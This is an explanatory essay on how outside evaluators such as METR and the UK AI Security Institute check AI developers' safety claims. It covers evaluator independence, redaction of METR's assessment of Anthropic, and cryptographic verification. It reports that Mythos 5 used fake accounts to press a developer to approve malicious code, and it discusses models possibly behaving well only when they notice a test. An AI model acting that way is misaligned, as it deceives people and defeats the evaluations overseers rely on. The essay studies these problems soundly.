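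Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verification is premature, because companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. She wants evaluators to investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders could then judge the evaluators too, and a company would gain less from choosing a friendly evaluator.

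### What makes an evaluator independent

Anthropic wants its evaluators to be expert and independent. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says they should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic's own arrangements don't fully meet them.

The most obvious difficulty is that the company pays its own evaluator. In September 2026 Anthropic engaged the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic pays Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, several developers would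 pay into one fund, so an evaluator who upset one of them wouldn't lose a client. Until such a fund exists, Accenture has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

METR doesn't accept cash from AI companies for its evaluations, but accepts free use of their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that this use is worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. This is a much weaker connection than a fee, and Gyges concedes that nobody can prove the money was meant for METR. METR also depends less on any one donor than it used to. METR (2026) reports raising commitments of around $71 million in six months.

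Personal ties to AI companies are harder for evaluators to avoid than shareholdings. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

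The AI Evaluator Forum has written an independence standard called AEF-1, and METR has used its checklist. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in it. The checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left such a job or hope to get one. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. One of Bak-Coleman's examples is a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the four-company report, whose AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

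A conflict of interest can also arise when a competitor of the company being assessed owns shares in the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor the following year. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't rule out the assessment because of it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire's work.

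Barring everyone with a recent connection to an AI company would exclude many of the people who understand the models. But disclosing such connections takes almost no effort and lets readers decide how much they matter.

A company's power to choose and dismiss its evaluator is probably a more serious problem than any of these ties. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators with the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could withdraw its access. Gyges treats this as the least of the objections, but METR's friendships and funding would matter less if Anthropic couldn't remove it. Evaluators who have to be invited back also have a reason to soften their reports, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address this.

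The right to publish gives an evaluator some protection. If METR can say publicly that Anthropic ended its access, Anthropic would look bad if it dismissed METR after a critical report. This works only if the public notices and the company cares about its reputation, but it is still much better than an agreement that lets the company silence the evaluator as well as dismiss it.

### Nuclear tests with secrets on both sides

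In some tests the evaluator has secrets too. Telling a dangerous answer about nuclear weapons from a wrong one requires classified knowledge, which Anthropic's staff generally can't have. In April 2024 Anthropic therefore began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic put a version of Claude in a top-secret computing environment, where the agency's specialists could question it.

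The specialists couldn't simply tell Anthropic which answers worried them and why, because the explanation might itself be a weapons secret. After about a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could share outside the classified environment. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into worrying and harmless ones. It tested the classifier on made-up conversations, which meant it didn't have to give users' real ones to the government. In August 2025 Anthropic said the classifier had been right 96 per cent of the time in preliminary tests.

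Anthropic could use the list but not check it, just as Dr Chen could use but not check the summary she received from ALPINE. The specialists knew much less than Anthropic about how the model had learned its answers. If Claude failed to produce a dangerous answer, its safeguards might have worked, or its training data might simply have contained too little about weapons. A later model might know more, so the agency has to repeat the tests.

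Outsiders can check even less, because they can't see the questions or the answers. Still, neither side had to reveal its most sensitive information, and Anthropic got a safeguard that it couldn't have designed alone. The method suits any subject in which a company knows its model but needs a government's knowledge of the danger.

### Evaluators from the government

Governments can also examine models without depending on developers for money. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several companies. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during AISI's tests, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI itself disclosed the incident, which shows the value of such tests but also their risk, since the developer had never agreed to take part.

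AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training may explain the improvement, or the newer models may have recognised that they were being tested. The difference matters because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test could be as dangerous in use as its predecessor. Readers learn more from a public disagreement like this than they would from a joint statement, because they can see which question remains open.

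The SAFE AI Act, a proposed US law, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Companies would then no longer choose their evaluators. The bill is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The models that prompted it will be out of date by then, but the companies and their incentives will probably have changed little.

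An examiner with legal authority could demand records and stay after writing a critical report, while METR can't be sure of doing either. But government evaluators also keep secrets. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, officials learned the details but the public did not. If government evaluators could report only to their own agency, they might make companies safer without giving anyone outside more reason to believe it. They might also go easy on a company whose models their own government relies on. Private evaluators with a right to publish would therefore still be useful if a law gave government examiners this authority, partly as a check on those examiners.

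### Evaluators as targets

An evaluator that works with several developers collects secrets from all of them. METR's most sensitive files can include details of companies' model architectures, training methods, release dates and internal incidents. If four developers each shared such details with the same four evaluators, each developer's secrets would be in five organisations instead of one. A thief who broke into any one evaluator could learn about all four developers.

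Attackers have already noticed METR. In March 2026 a researcher there put an AI tool on a personal server, and a flaw in the tool silently disabled its login check. METR (2026) explains that an attacker stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up about $600,000 worth of usage in three weeks. The developer had given METR this usage for free, so there was no bill to alert anyone. METR's staff were also accustomed to running very large tests, so the extra traffic didn't stand out.

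In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff, possibly to gain access to the most advanced models. During the same period, METR had accidentally put some sensitive model data in a database that an outsider could have reached through a software bug. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. METR believes nobody stole sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

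METR also protects secrets by limiting which of its own staff can see them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. In the 2025 pilot, only a small team could read Anthropic's material at first, although METR later got permission to share information about the report with the rest of its core staff. As with a company's own compartments, the person best able to notice a flaw may not have access to the material that contains it.

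Embedding evaluators in a company should reduce the risk of theft, because they can work on its laptops without taking its secrets off its systems. But the company may be able to see what they search for and which documents they open. This could reveal an evaluator's suspicion and give the company time to prepare an answer, so the agreement should say who can read the evaluator's notes and logs.

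Few organisations can do this work. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR has agreed to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a weakness in its methods could affect what the public believes about two leading developers. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. If a second organisation could repeat METR's tests on the same model, METR's mistakes would be easier to find, but the developer would have to trust another group with its secrets.

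## What redaction leaves for the public to judge

Embedded evaluators may see nearly everything a company knows about a risk, but the public sees only what remains after redaction, the removal of specified information from a document before others read it. Readers can't tell whether a gap in a report once held a customer's name or the main evidence for the conclusion. METR tries to help them with a redaction summary, a public statement of whether the company removed anything and whether METR's conclusions depend on what was removed.

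### Describing what is missing

Sometimes a reviewer can list what was removed. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato told readers that the published version lacked some details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said these omissions did not affect METR's conclusions. Readers had to take that claim on trust, but they knew roughly what was missing, and anyone who had read the original could have disputed the list.

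A count of redactions is less useful on its own. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it read a version containing five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public one. From the count alone, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic removed five names or most of an argument. A reviewer can also disclose lesser changes than redactions, as Jurkovic and colleagues did when they mentioned minor edits made in response to Anthropic's feedback.

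A report with no redactions may withhold more than a heavily redacted one, because a company can omit information without leaving a visible gap. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 claims about automated research, Anthropic had no specific redactions it wanted METR to comment on. But the claims relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, which Anthropic had only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest.

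Describing a removal can also reveal the secret. Suppose a reviewer has to cut a sentence saying that reusing old training runs made a new model 40 per cent cheaper. If she writes that she removed the savings from reusing old training runs, rivals learn that the method works. She could write only that she removed a figure about efficiency, but then readers couldn't judge how much the figure matters.

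American courts faced this problem in the 1970s. A journalist asked the CIA for records of its attempts to keep the press from reporting on the Glomar Explorer, a ship built secretly to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency would neither confirm nor deny having such records, because either answer might reveal something. Agencies still use this kind of reply, known as a "Glomar response".

### How METR measured the pace of research at Anthropic

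METR faced the same difficulty in November 2026, when it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. It held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

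METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These are tasks a computer can grade, unlike messier work such as deciding which experiment to try next. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most but not all of the team agreed on the estimate.

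The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic adapted from one designed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. For dating an unreleased model, a useful choice was the day most Anthropic employees could start using it. METR's main estimate was that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. To illustrate with invented figures, a rise of 10 points a year before October 2025 would become 19 points a year afterwards.

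That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and assume a distribution of task difficulty. Unlike length, ability has no natural unit, so an analyst who spaces the hardest tasks further apart will make recent progress look faster. Changing this assumption gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

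Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The index may also miss the abilities that matter most for research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calculates that Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 was ahead by only about a month of progress on the index. But on Anthropic's test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5.

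METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the increase, though it was very unsure. On that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would have reached only 1.2 without the extra help.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it needn't contradict a doubling of the overall pace. Suppose people's own work took 55 per cent of the time needed to improve a model, and waiting for computers took the rest. Making their work 12 times faster would cut the total time to 0.45 + 0.55/12 of what it was, or about half.

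### What readers can check

In its redaction summary, METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the best evidence because, according to Anthropic, confidential details could speed up its rivals. METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, using notes in the text and a published table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

| Question | What readers can examine | What they have to trust METR about |
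|---|---|---|
| How fast is Anthropic improving its models? | The index, its interval and the alternative analyses | Key intermediate measures |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Staff's accounts and the informal polls | Estimates of algorithmic progress, and the judgement behind the 80 per cent figure |
| Could anything soon slow the work down? | METR's conclusion that it saw no clear bottleneck | Details of the bottlenecks it considered |
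| What will the next models do? | Staff's reports of early "signs of life" in autonomous research | Forecasts for future models |

The public part of the assessment is still useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. But readers can't test those models, and METR neither asked for nor received access to them. It relied on Anthropic's scores, so a mistake in Anthropic's testing could have carried over into METR's estimate.

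Readers can also infer a little about the hidden evidence. METR's overall estimate of about 2 is close to the 1.9 it got from the index, so the hidden evidence probably didn't strongly contradict the index. It may have supported a doubling, or parts of it may have conflicted. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other scientists' opinions would be especially valuable on evidence like this, but those scientists can't see it. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

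METR did give readers some help in assessing its motives. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. Mowshowitz observes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which makes it less likely that they saw only what they expected to see. None of this shows that they interpreted the hidden data correctly.

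Some evidence was missing because METR never received it. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so there was no finding to redact, and a summary that covered only redactions would have missed the cancellation. Readers know about it because METR disclosed it separately.

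### Two versions of the August report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with what the company had written privately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that, according to Anthropic, the work was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

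The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a pace 1.97 times as fast. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

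The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, but it would have been just as true if the estimate had been 1.3. Similarly, a forecaster who sees a 45 per cent chance of rain could announce that it will stay dry. That is the likelier outcome, but anyone planning an outdoor wedding would want to know the chance of rain.

Readers had good reason to want the fuller version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

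METR's November estimate does not show that the August sentence was false. Anthropic was comparing its pace with what it would have been without AI, while METR was comparing it with an earlier period, so METR's doubling includes causes other than AI. On METR's central figures, AI raised the pace from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.7, or somewhat higher if the help AI was already giving before October 2025 is counted. The fair criticism is that Anthropic gave the public a more certain answer than it had written down privately.

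Protecting secrets doesn't explain the difference very well. Learning that Anthropic might have passed a factor of 2 wouldn't help a rival train a better model. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, but it let METR publish the comparison. That is to Anthropic's credit, but it also suggests that the missing qualification wasn't too sensitive to publish.

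Mowshowitz's moderately favourable view of the August report depended on Anthropic "not silently omitting the worst of it". He also noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the report but had not done so. METR's later comparison shows that Anthropic omitted something relevant without leaving a gap readers could notice, though it doesn't show that Anthropic omitted the worst.

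### Publishing evidence or sharing it with evaluators

Cotra, giving her own views rather than METR's, proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can, which she calls evidence transparency. Without agreed rules like those accountants use, the public learns little from an evaluator's approval beyond the fact that one group of experts felt reassured. Cotra accepts that outsiders must generally trust evaluators not to lie, but she doesn't think outsiders should also have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions.

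She also argues that publishing the evidence would help companies learn from one another. Competitors find it legally and socially awkward to share details in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, which are often too vague for others to copy the work. Publication would also bring in scientists from outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain than company staff from moving quickly.

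Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It aims to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding and its own.

The November assessment supports Cotra's point about standards. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices for which there are no set rules, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. An auditor with a checklist could have confirmed that Anthropic did its calculation properly, but not that it chose the right calculation.

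Her hope that companies will learn from one another fits this case less well. Publishing a better way to monitor AI agents can make a company's rivals safer, but publishing which parts of training AI has accelerated most may only make them faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly for this reason, while acknowledging that they made METR's work harder to check.

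Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and the company's reluctance to speed up its rivals is at least consistent with that. But a company that cared only about its lead would make the same redactions, and McCandlish also called the details commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't tell the two motives apart.

Under Anthropic's approach, METR learned enough to correct the impression left by the August report, but everyone else learned much less. Although Anthropic had said that evaluators would share evidence as well as conclusions, METR could freely publish its main conclusions but only a minority of its best evidence.

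Smaller or temporary redactions might have met both sides' concerns. In a few years, figures on algorithmic progress in 2026 will probably be of little value to rivals, but scientists could still use them to judge METR's interpretation. Anthropic could therefore set a date for releasing them. It could also let a few scientists unconnected to METR read the removed evidence now and say publicly whether they agree with METR.

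Cotra doesn't demand that evaluators publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack explained its methods but left out its prompts and code, and she thought a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she could. Few readers could do the same with the November assessment. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting any report. That compromise is reasonable for a first attempt but would be a poor permanent arrangement.

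### The law on redaction

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish when this is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the original information for five years.

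This amounts to a redaction summary written by the developer. But the developer doesn't have to say whether its conclusions depend on the redacted material, and no independent person has to agree that the redactions were necessary. The trade secrets exception alone could cover much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

Older American rules on redaction give outsiders more control.

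| Rule | What a publisher may remove | What it must explain | Who can check the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Trade secrets, details that would endanger security or safety, and legally protected information | The character and justification of the redaction, as far as secrecy allows | Presumably the state's attorney general, during an investigation |
| Securities rules on contracts that companies file | Terms that are not material to investors and that the company treats as private | Where it made each cut, with a notice on the first page | Staff at the securities regulator, on request |
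| Freedom of Information Act | Information in nine exempt categories | How much it removed and under which exemption, unless this would reveal too much | A federal judge, in private |

Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out. Under the securities rule, a company can't cut a contract term that matters to investors just because it is confidential. A similar rule for risk reports would forbid companies from removing evidence that the conclusions depend on, and would have blocked many of the November redactions. But companies might respond by showing evaluators less. The freedom of information rule seems a better model, because a judge can read the withheld text and order its release if the agency's reason is poor.

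New York's legislature passed a stronger bill than California's in June 2025. It would have required developers to keep unredacted safety protocols for as long as they deployed a model, plus five years, and to let state officials see them with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law.

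Keeping an unredacted original is useful only if someone can later demand it and confirm that the company hasn't changed it. SB 53 gives the public no right to see the unredacted text, even after five years. A published digital fingerprint of the document could at least prove that nobody had altered it.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic could defend its August sentence by pointing out that its central estimate was below 2. The attorney general would have to show that leaving out the uncertainty was materially misleading. That would be difficult because the company had also told readers that AI was making its research significantly faster.

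The redaction rules in SB 53 cover only documents that developers publish to comply with that law. METR published the November assessment itself, so its agreement with Anthropic determined what Anthropic could remove. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks legislators should ask for the full assessment. A committee could then read the evidence without Anthropic's consent, though it would need scientific advisers to interpret the evidence and would have to prevent leaks.

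## Checking a claim without seeing the secret

Readers of METR's November assessment had to trust METR about evidence that only METR and Anthropic had seen. Cryptography, special hardware and independent reviewers can sometimes replace part of that trust with a check, though each confirms less than people may assume.

Suppose a company says that its unreleased model refused 9,800 of 10,000 dangerous requests. It won't publish the model's weights or the list of requests, which would give criminals ideas. Five methods can each confirm part of the claim.

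| Method | What goes in | What outsiders can confirm | What stays unproved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A secret document and a random number | The document existed by a certain date and hasn't changed | Whether the document is true | Almost nothing |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Secret data and a public program | The program gave the stated result on the secret data | Whether the program tests the right thing | A great deal of computing |
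| Signed enclave result | A secret model, a secret test and an agreed program | The agreed program ran on a genuine chip and gave this result | Whether the chip is secure and the test is any good | Special hardware |
| Machine-checked proof | A formal statement and a complete proof | The statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement means what readers think | Writing the proof, and experts' time to read the statement |
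| Rerun by a third party | The data, the code and the reported results | A reviewer got the same numbers | Whether the data and method are sound | The reviewer's time, and one more person who knows the secret |

### Commitments

In a cryptographic commitment, the owner of a secret document publishes a fingerprint of it but keeps the document private. The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, often 256 bits long. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string.

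To commit to its test results, the company takes the secret text m, picks a long random number r, and applies the hash function H to both:

c = H(r, m)

The company publishes c. When it is ready to reveal the text, it releases r and m, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the result is c, the company already had exactly this text when it published c.

The random number r stops people from guessing the text. If m were the sentence "The model refused N of 10,000 requests", there would be only 10,001 possible versions. Without r, a rival could hash them all on a laptop in less than a second and see which one matched. If r is 256 bits long, the rival would have to try each version with up to 2²⁵⁶ random numbers, which is impossible in practice. The company must also keep r safe, because without it nobody can open the commitment.

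Commitments are so easy to make that institutions could use them routinely. If OpenAI had published a commitment to its working notes on the day its team chose a method for the Navier–Stokes problem, it could later have proved that the notes existed by then. Buckmaster could have done the same with his unpublished work. When a developer publishes a redacted safety document under California's law, it could also publish a commitment to the unredacted original.

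A commitment proves that a claim existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that it is true. The company could invent its results, commit to them and open the commitment a year later without any mismatch. It could also commit to ten different forecasts and open only the one that came true. To prevent this selective opening, it would have to number its commitments in a public register and promise to open all of them by a fixed date. Readers could then at least count the ones it failed to open.

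### Checking a random sample

A commitment is more useful if an auditor can look at some of the records behind it. The company hashes each of its 10,000 records with a separate random number, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one string remains. It publishes only that string. Cryptographers call this arrangement a Merkle tree. The company can later reveal a single record, together with 14 hashes that connect it to the published string, and keep the other 9,999 secret.

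Suppose 5 per cent of the records are false and the auditor can recognise a false one. Each random check has a 95 per cent chance of turning up a true record, so the probability that 60 checks find at least one false record is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. Sixty checks would work just as well on ten million records. If only one record in 1,000 were false, however, they would find a false one only about 6 per cent of the time.

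The calculation fails if the company chooses the records. It has 9,500 true ones, so it can show the auditor 60 of those and hide every false one. It can also cheat if it learns the auditor's choice before it commits, because it can then correct those 60 records and leave the rest. The company therefore has to commit first, and the choice should come from something neither side controls, such as a public lottery drawn the next day.

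Many computer proofs calculate which items to check from the commitment itself instead of using a lottery. The company can't predict which records this will select, but it can change a random number, get a new commitment and try again. A cheat with a 4.6 per cent chance of drawing a clean sample would need about 22 attempts on average, which a computer can make almost instantly.

The remedy is a bigger sample. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that checks random parts of an AI model's computation and allows for a cheat who makes 2⁶⁴ attempts. If half of the parts are bad, 105 checks will all miss them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so a cheat who makes 2⁶⁴ attempts has about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success. To get the same protection when 5 per cent of the records are false, an auditor would need about 1,400 checks instead of 60.

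### Google's hidden quantum circuit

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the secret behind it. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, a 2026 article by the security company Trail of Bits, gives a toy example in which a program adds two secret numbers and publishes the total. The proof convinces anyone that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but it doesn't reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

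In a common design, the prover records every step of the program in a large table and encodes the table as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is about a million and the checker picks a point at random from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, a polynomial that encodes even one false entry will match the correct one with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁸. A single error therefore changes the polynomial's value at nearly every point the checker might pick, whereas in ordinary sampling the checker finds a false record only by picking that record. Random numbers mixed into the polynomials hide the rest of the table.

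Google used such a proof in March 2026 to announce a discovery without publishing it. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, reported two ways for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin with fewer computing resources. They withheld the circuits, the lists of operations the computer would carry out, because these might help attackers. They also wanted people to believe their resource estimates. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* argues that an unsupported estimate could itself damage confidence in a currency.

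The secret input was a circuit, and the public program was a simulator that tested it. The program first published a hash of the circuit. It then used the circuit's contents to generate 9,024 test problems, so that Google couldn't pick easy ones, and confirmed that the circuit solved them all. Finally, it counted the circuit's resources. One of the two circuits used at most 1,175 qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits) and 2.7 million of the gates hardest to build. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1 per cent of problems would have at most a 0.99⁹⁰²⁴ chance, or about 2⁻¹³⁰, of passing every test.

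The proof covers only one step of the attack, the addition of two points on a curve. The full attack needs 28 such steps, each with a table lookup that takes about 3 × 2¹⁶ gates. The total is 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million gates, within the 90 million that Babbush and colleagues announced. Readers can check this calculation by ordinary means because it uses published methods. No proof covers the estimate that the attack would take minutes on a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits, since that depends on hardware nobody has built.

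Two weeks later, Trail of Bits produced a proof that seemed to beat Google's on every measure. Its circuit used almost 6 million resource-intensive gates, but the count came out as zero because a bug in Google's simulator let some operations run without being counted. Another bug let the circuit erase information in a way that no real quantum circuit can. Google's verification software accepted the forgery, and in a sense this was correct, because the simulator really had run and counted zero of those gates.

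Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. The forgery showed that people who accepted the original proof had relied on Google's programmers as well as on mathematics. Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had published the simulator and clear instructions for using it, so outsiders still needed to be able to inspect everything around the secret.

The secret lasted about two months. In June, Gidney (2026) reported in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria in Rennes, had built circuits that needed similar resources and slightly fewer of the resource-intensive gates. Schrottenloher had combined ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney, who co-wrote the Google paper, congratulated him and concluded that the team should simply have published.

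Gidney's three reasons are that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find, and that criminals learn from the announcement whom to threaten. All three apply to any believable announcement of a hidden result, however its owner proves it. Zero-knowledge proofs strengthen these reasons by making the announcement more believable. Schrottenloher's paper was also a better check on Google's claim than the proof was, because other researchers can read his circuits and improve them.

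### Proving which model answered

The same technique can show which AI model produced a reply. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed using it for evaluations, so that a developer could prove that a model with fixed, private weights had reached a stated benchmark score. The obstacle was the amount of computation required. Rothblum, writing for the proof company Succinct, cites an estimate that proving a computation with the best general-purpose systems takes ten thousand to a million times as much work as running it.

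Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a much faster system that the company built with researchers from several other institutions. A provider publishes a commitment to a model's weights, then attaches a proof to each reply showing that those weights produced it. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model with 400 billion parameters. Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) reports that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second.

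Much of the gain comes from fitting the method to the model. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) explains that the work grows with the 17 billion parameters Maverick uses for each token, not all 400 billion, and that the system proves requests in batches after the model has answered them. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports most of the measured overhead.

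| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Making proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip |
| Storing a proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Comparison with running the model normally | About 72 times the chip time, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

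Few companies would pay 72 times as much for every reply, but an evaluator doesn't need a proof of every reply. If the invented company's model were the size of Maverick and each of the 10,000 requests took 1,024 tokens, one chip could prove the whole test in about 26 hours. The proofs would fill 188 gigabytes and take about two days to check on one machine. Proving a random sample of 60 requests would take about ten minutes.

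Those proofs would show that the committed model gave the answers, but not that the company counted the refusals correctly or that the requests were hard enough to be a fair test. They also wouldn't show that customers get the same model, unless customers' replies came with proofs too. A company could also use a more dangerous model internally and never commit to it.

FlashProve has limits that matter for safety tests. It can't yet handle requests longer than 1,024 tokens, which rules out most work by AI agents. Anthropic calls FlashProve "intermediate progress". The team wrote machine-checked proofs of its main security guarantees, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match. A mismatch could allow the kind of bug that Trail of Bits exploited.

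Song's more basic objection is that FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while companies run their models with rounded decimals. The rounding makes little difference at first, but on a long reply the two versions can choose different words, and then an honest company can't produce a proof. Song's own system instead commits to the computation that ran and checks random parts of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also uses commitments and random checks, and cuts proving times from minutes to milliseconds on models including Llama-2-7B.

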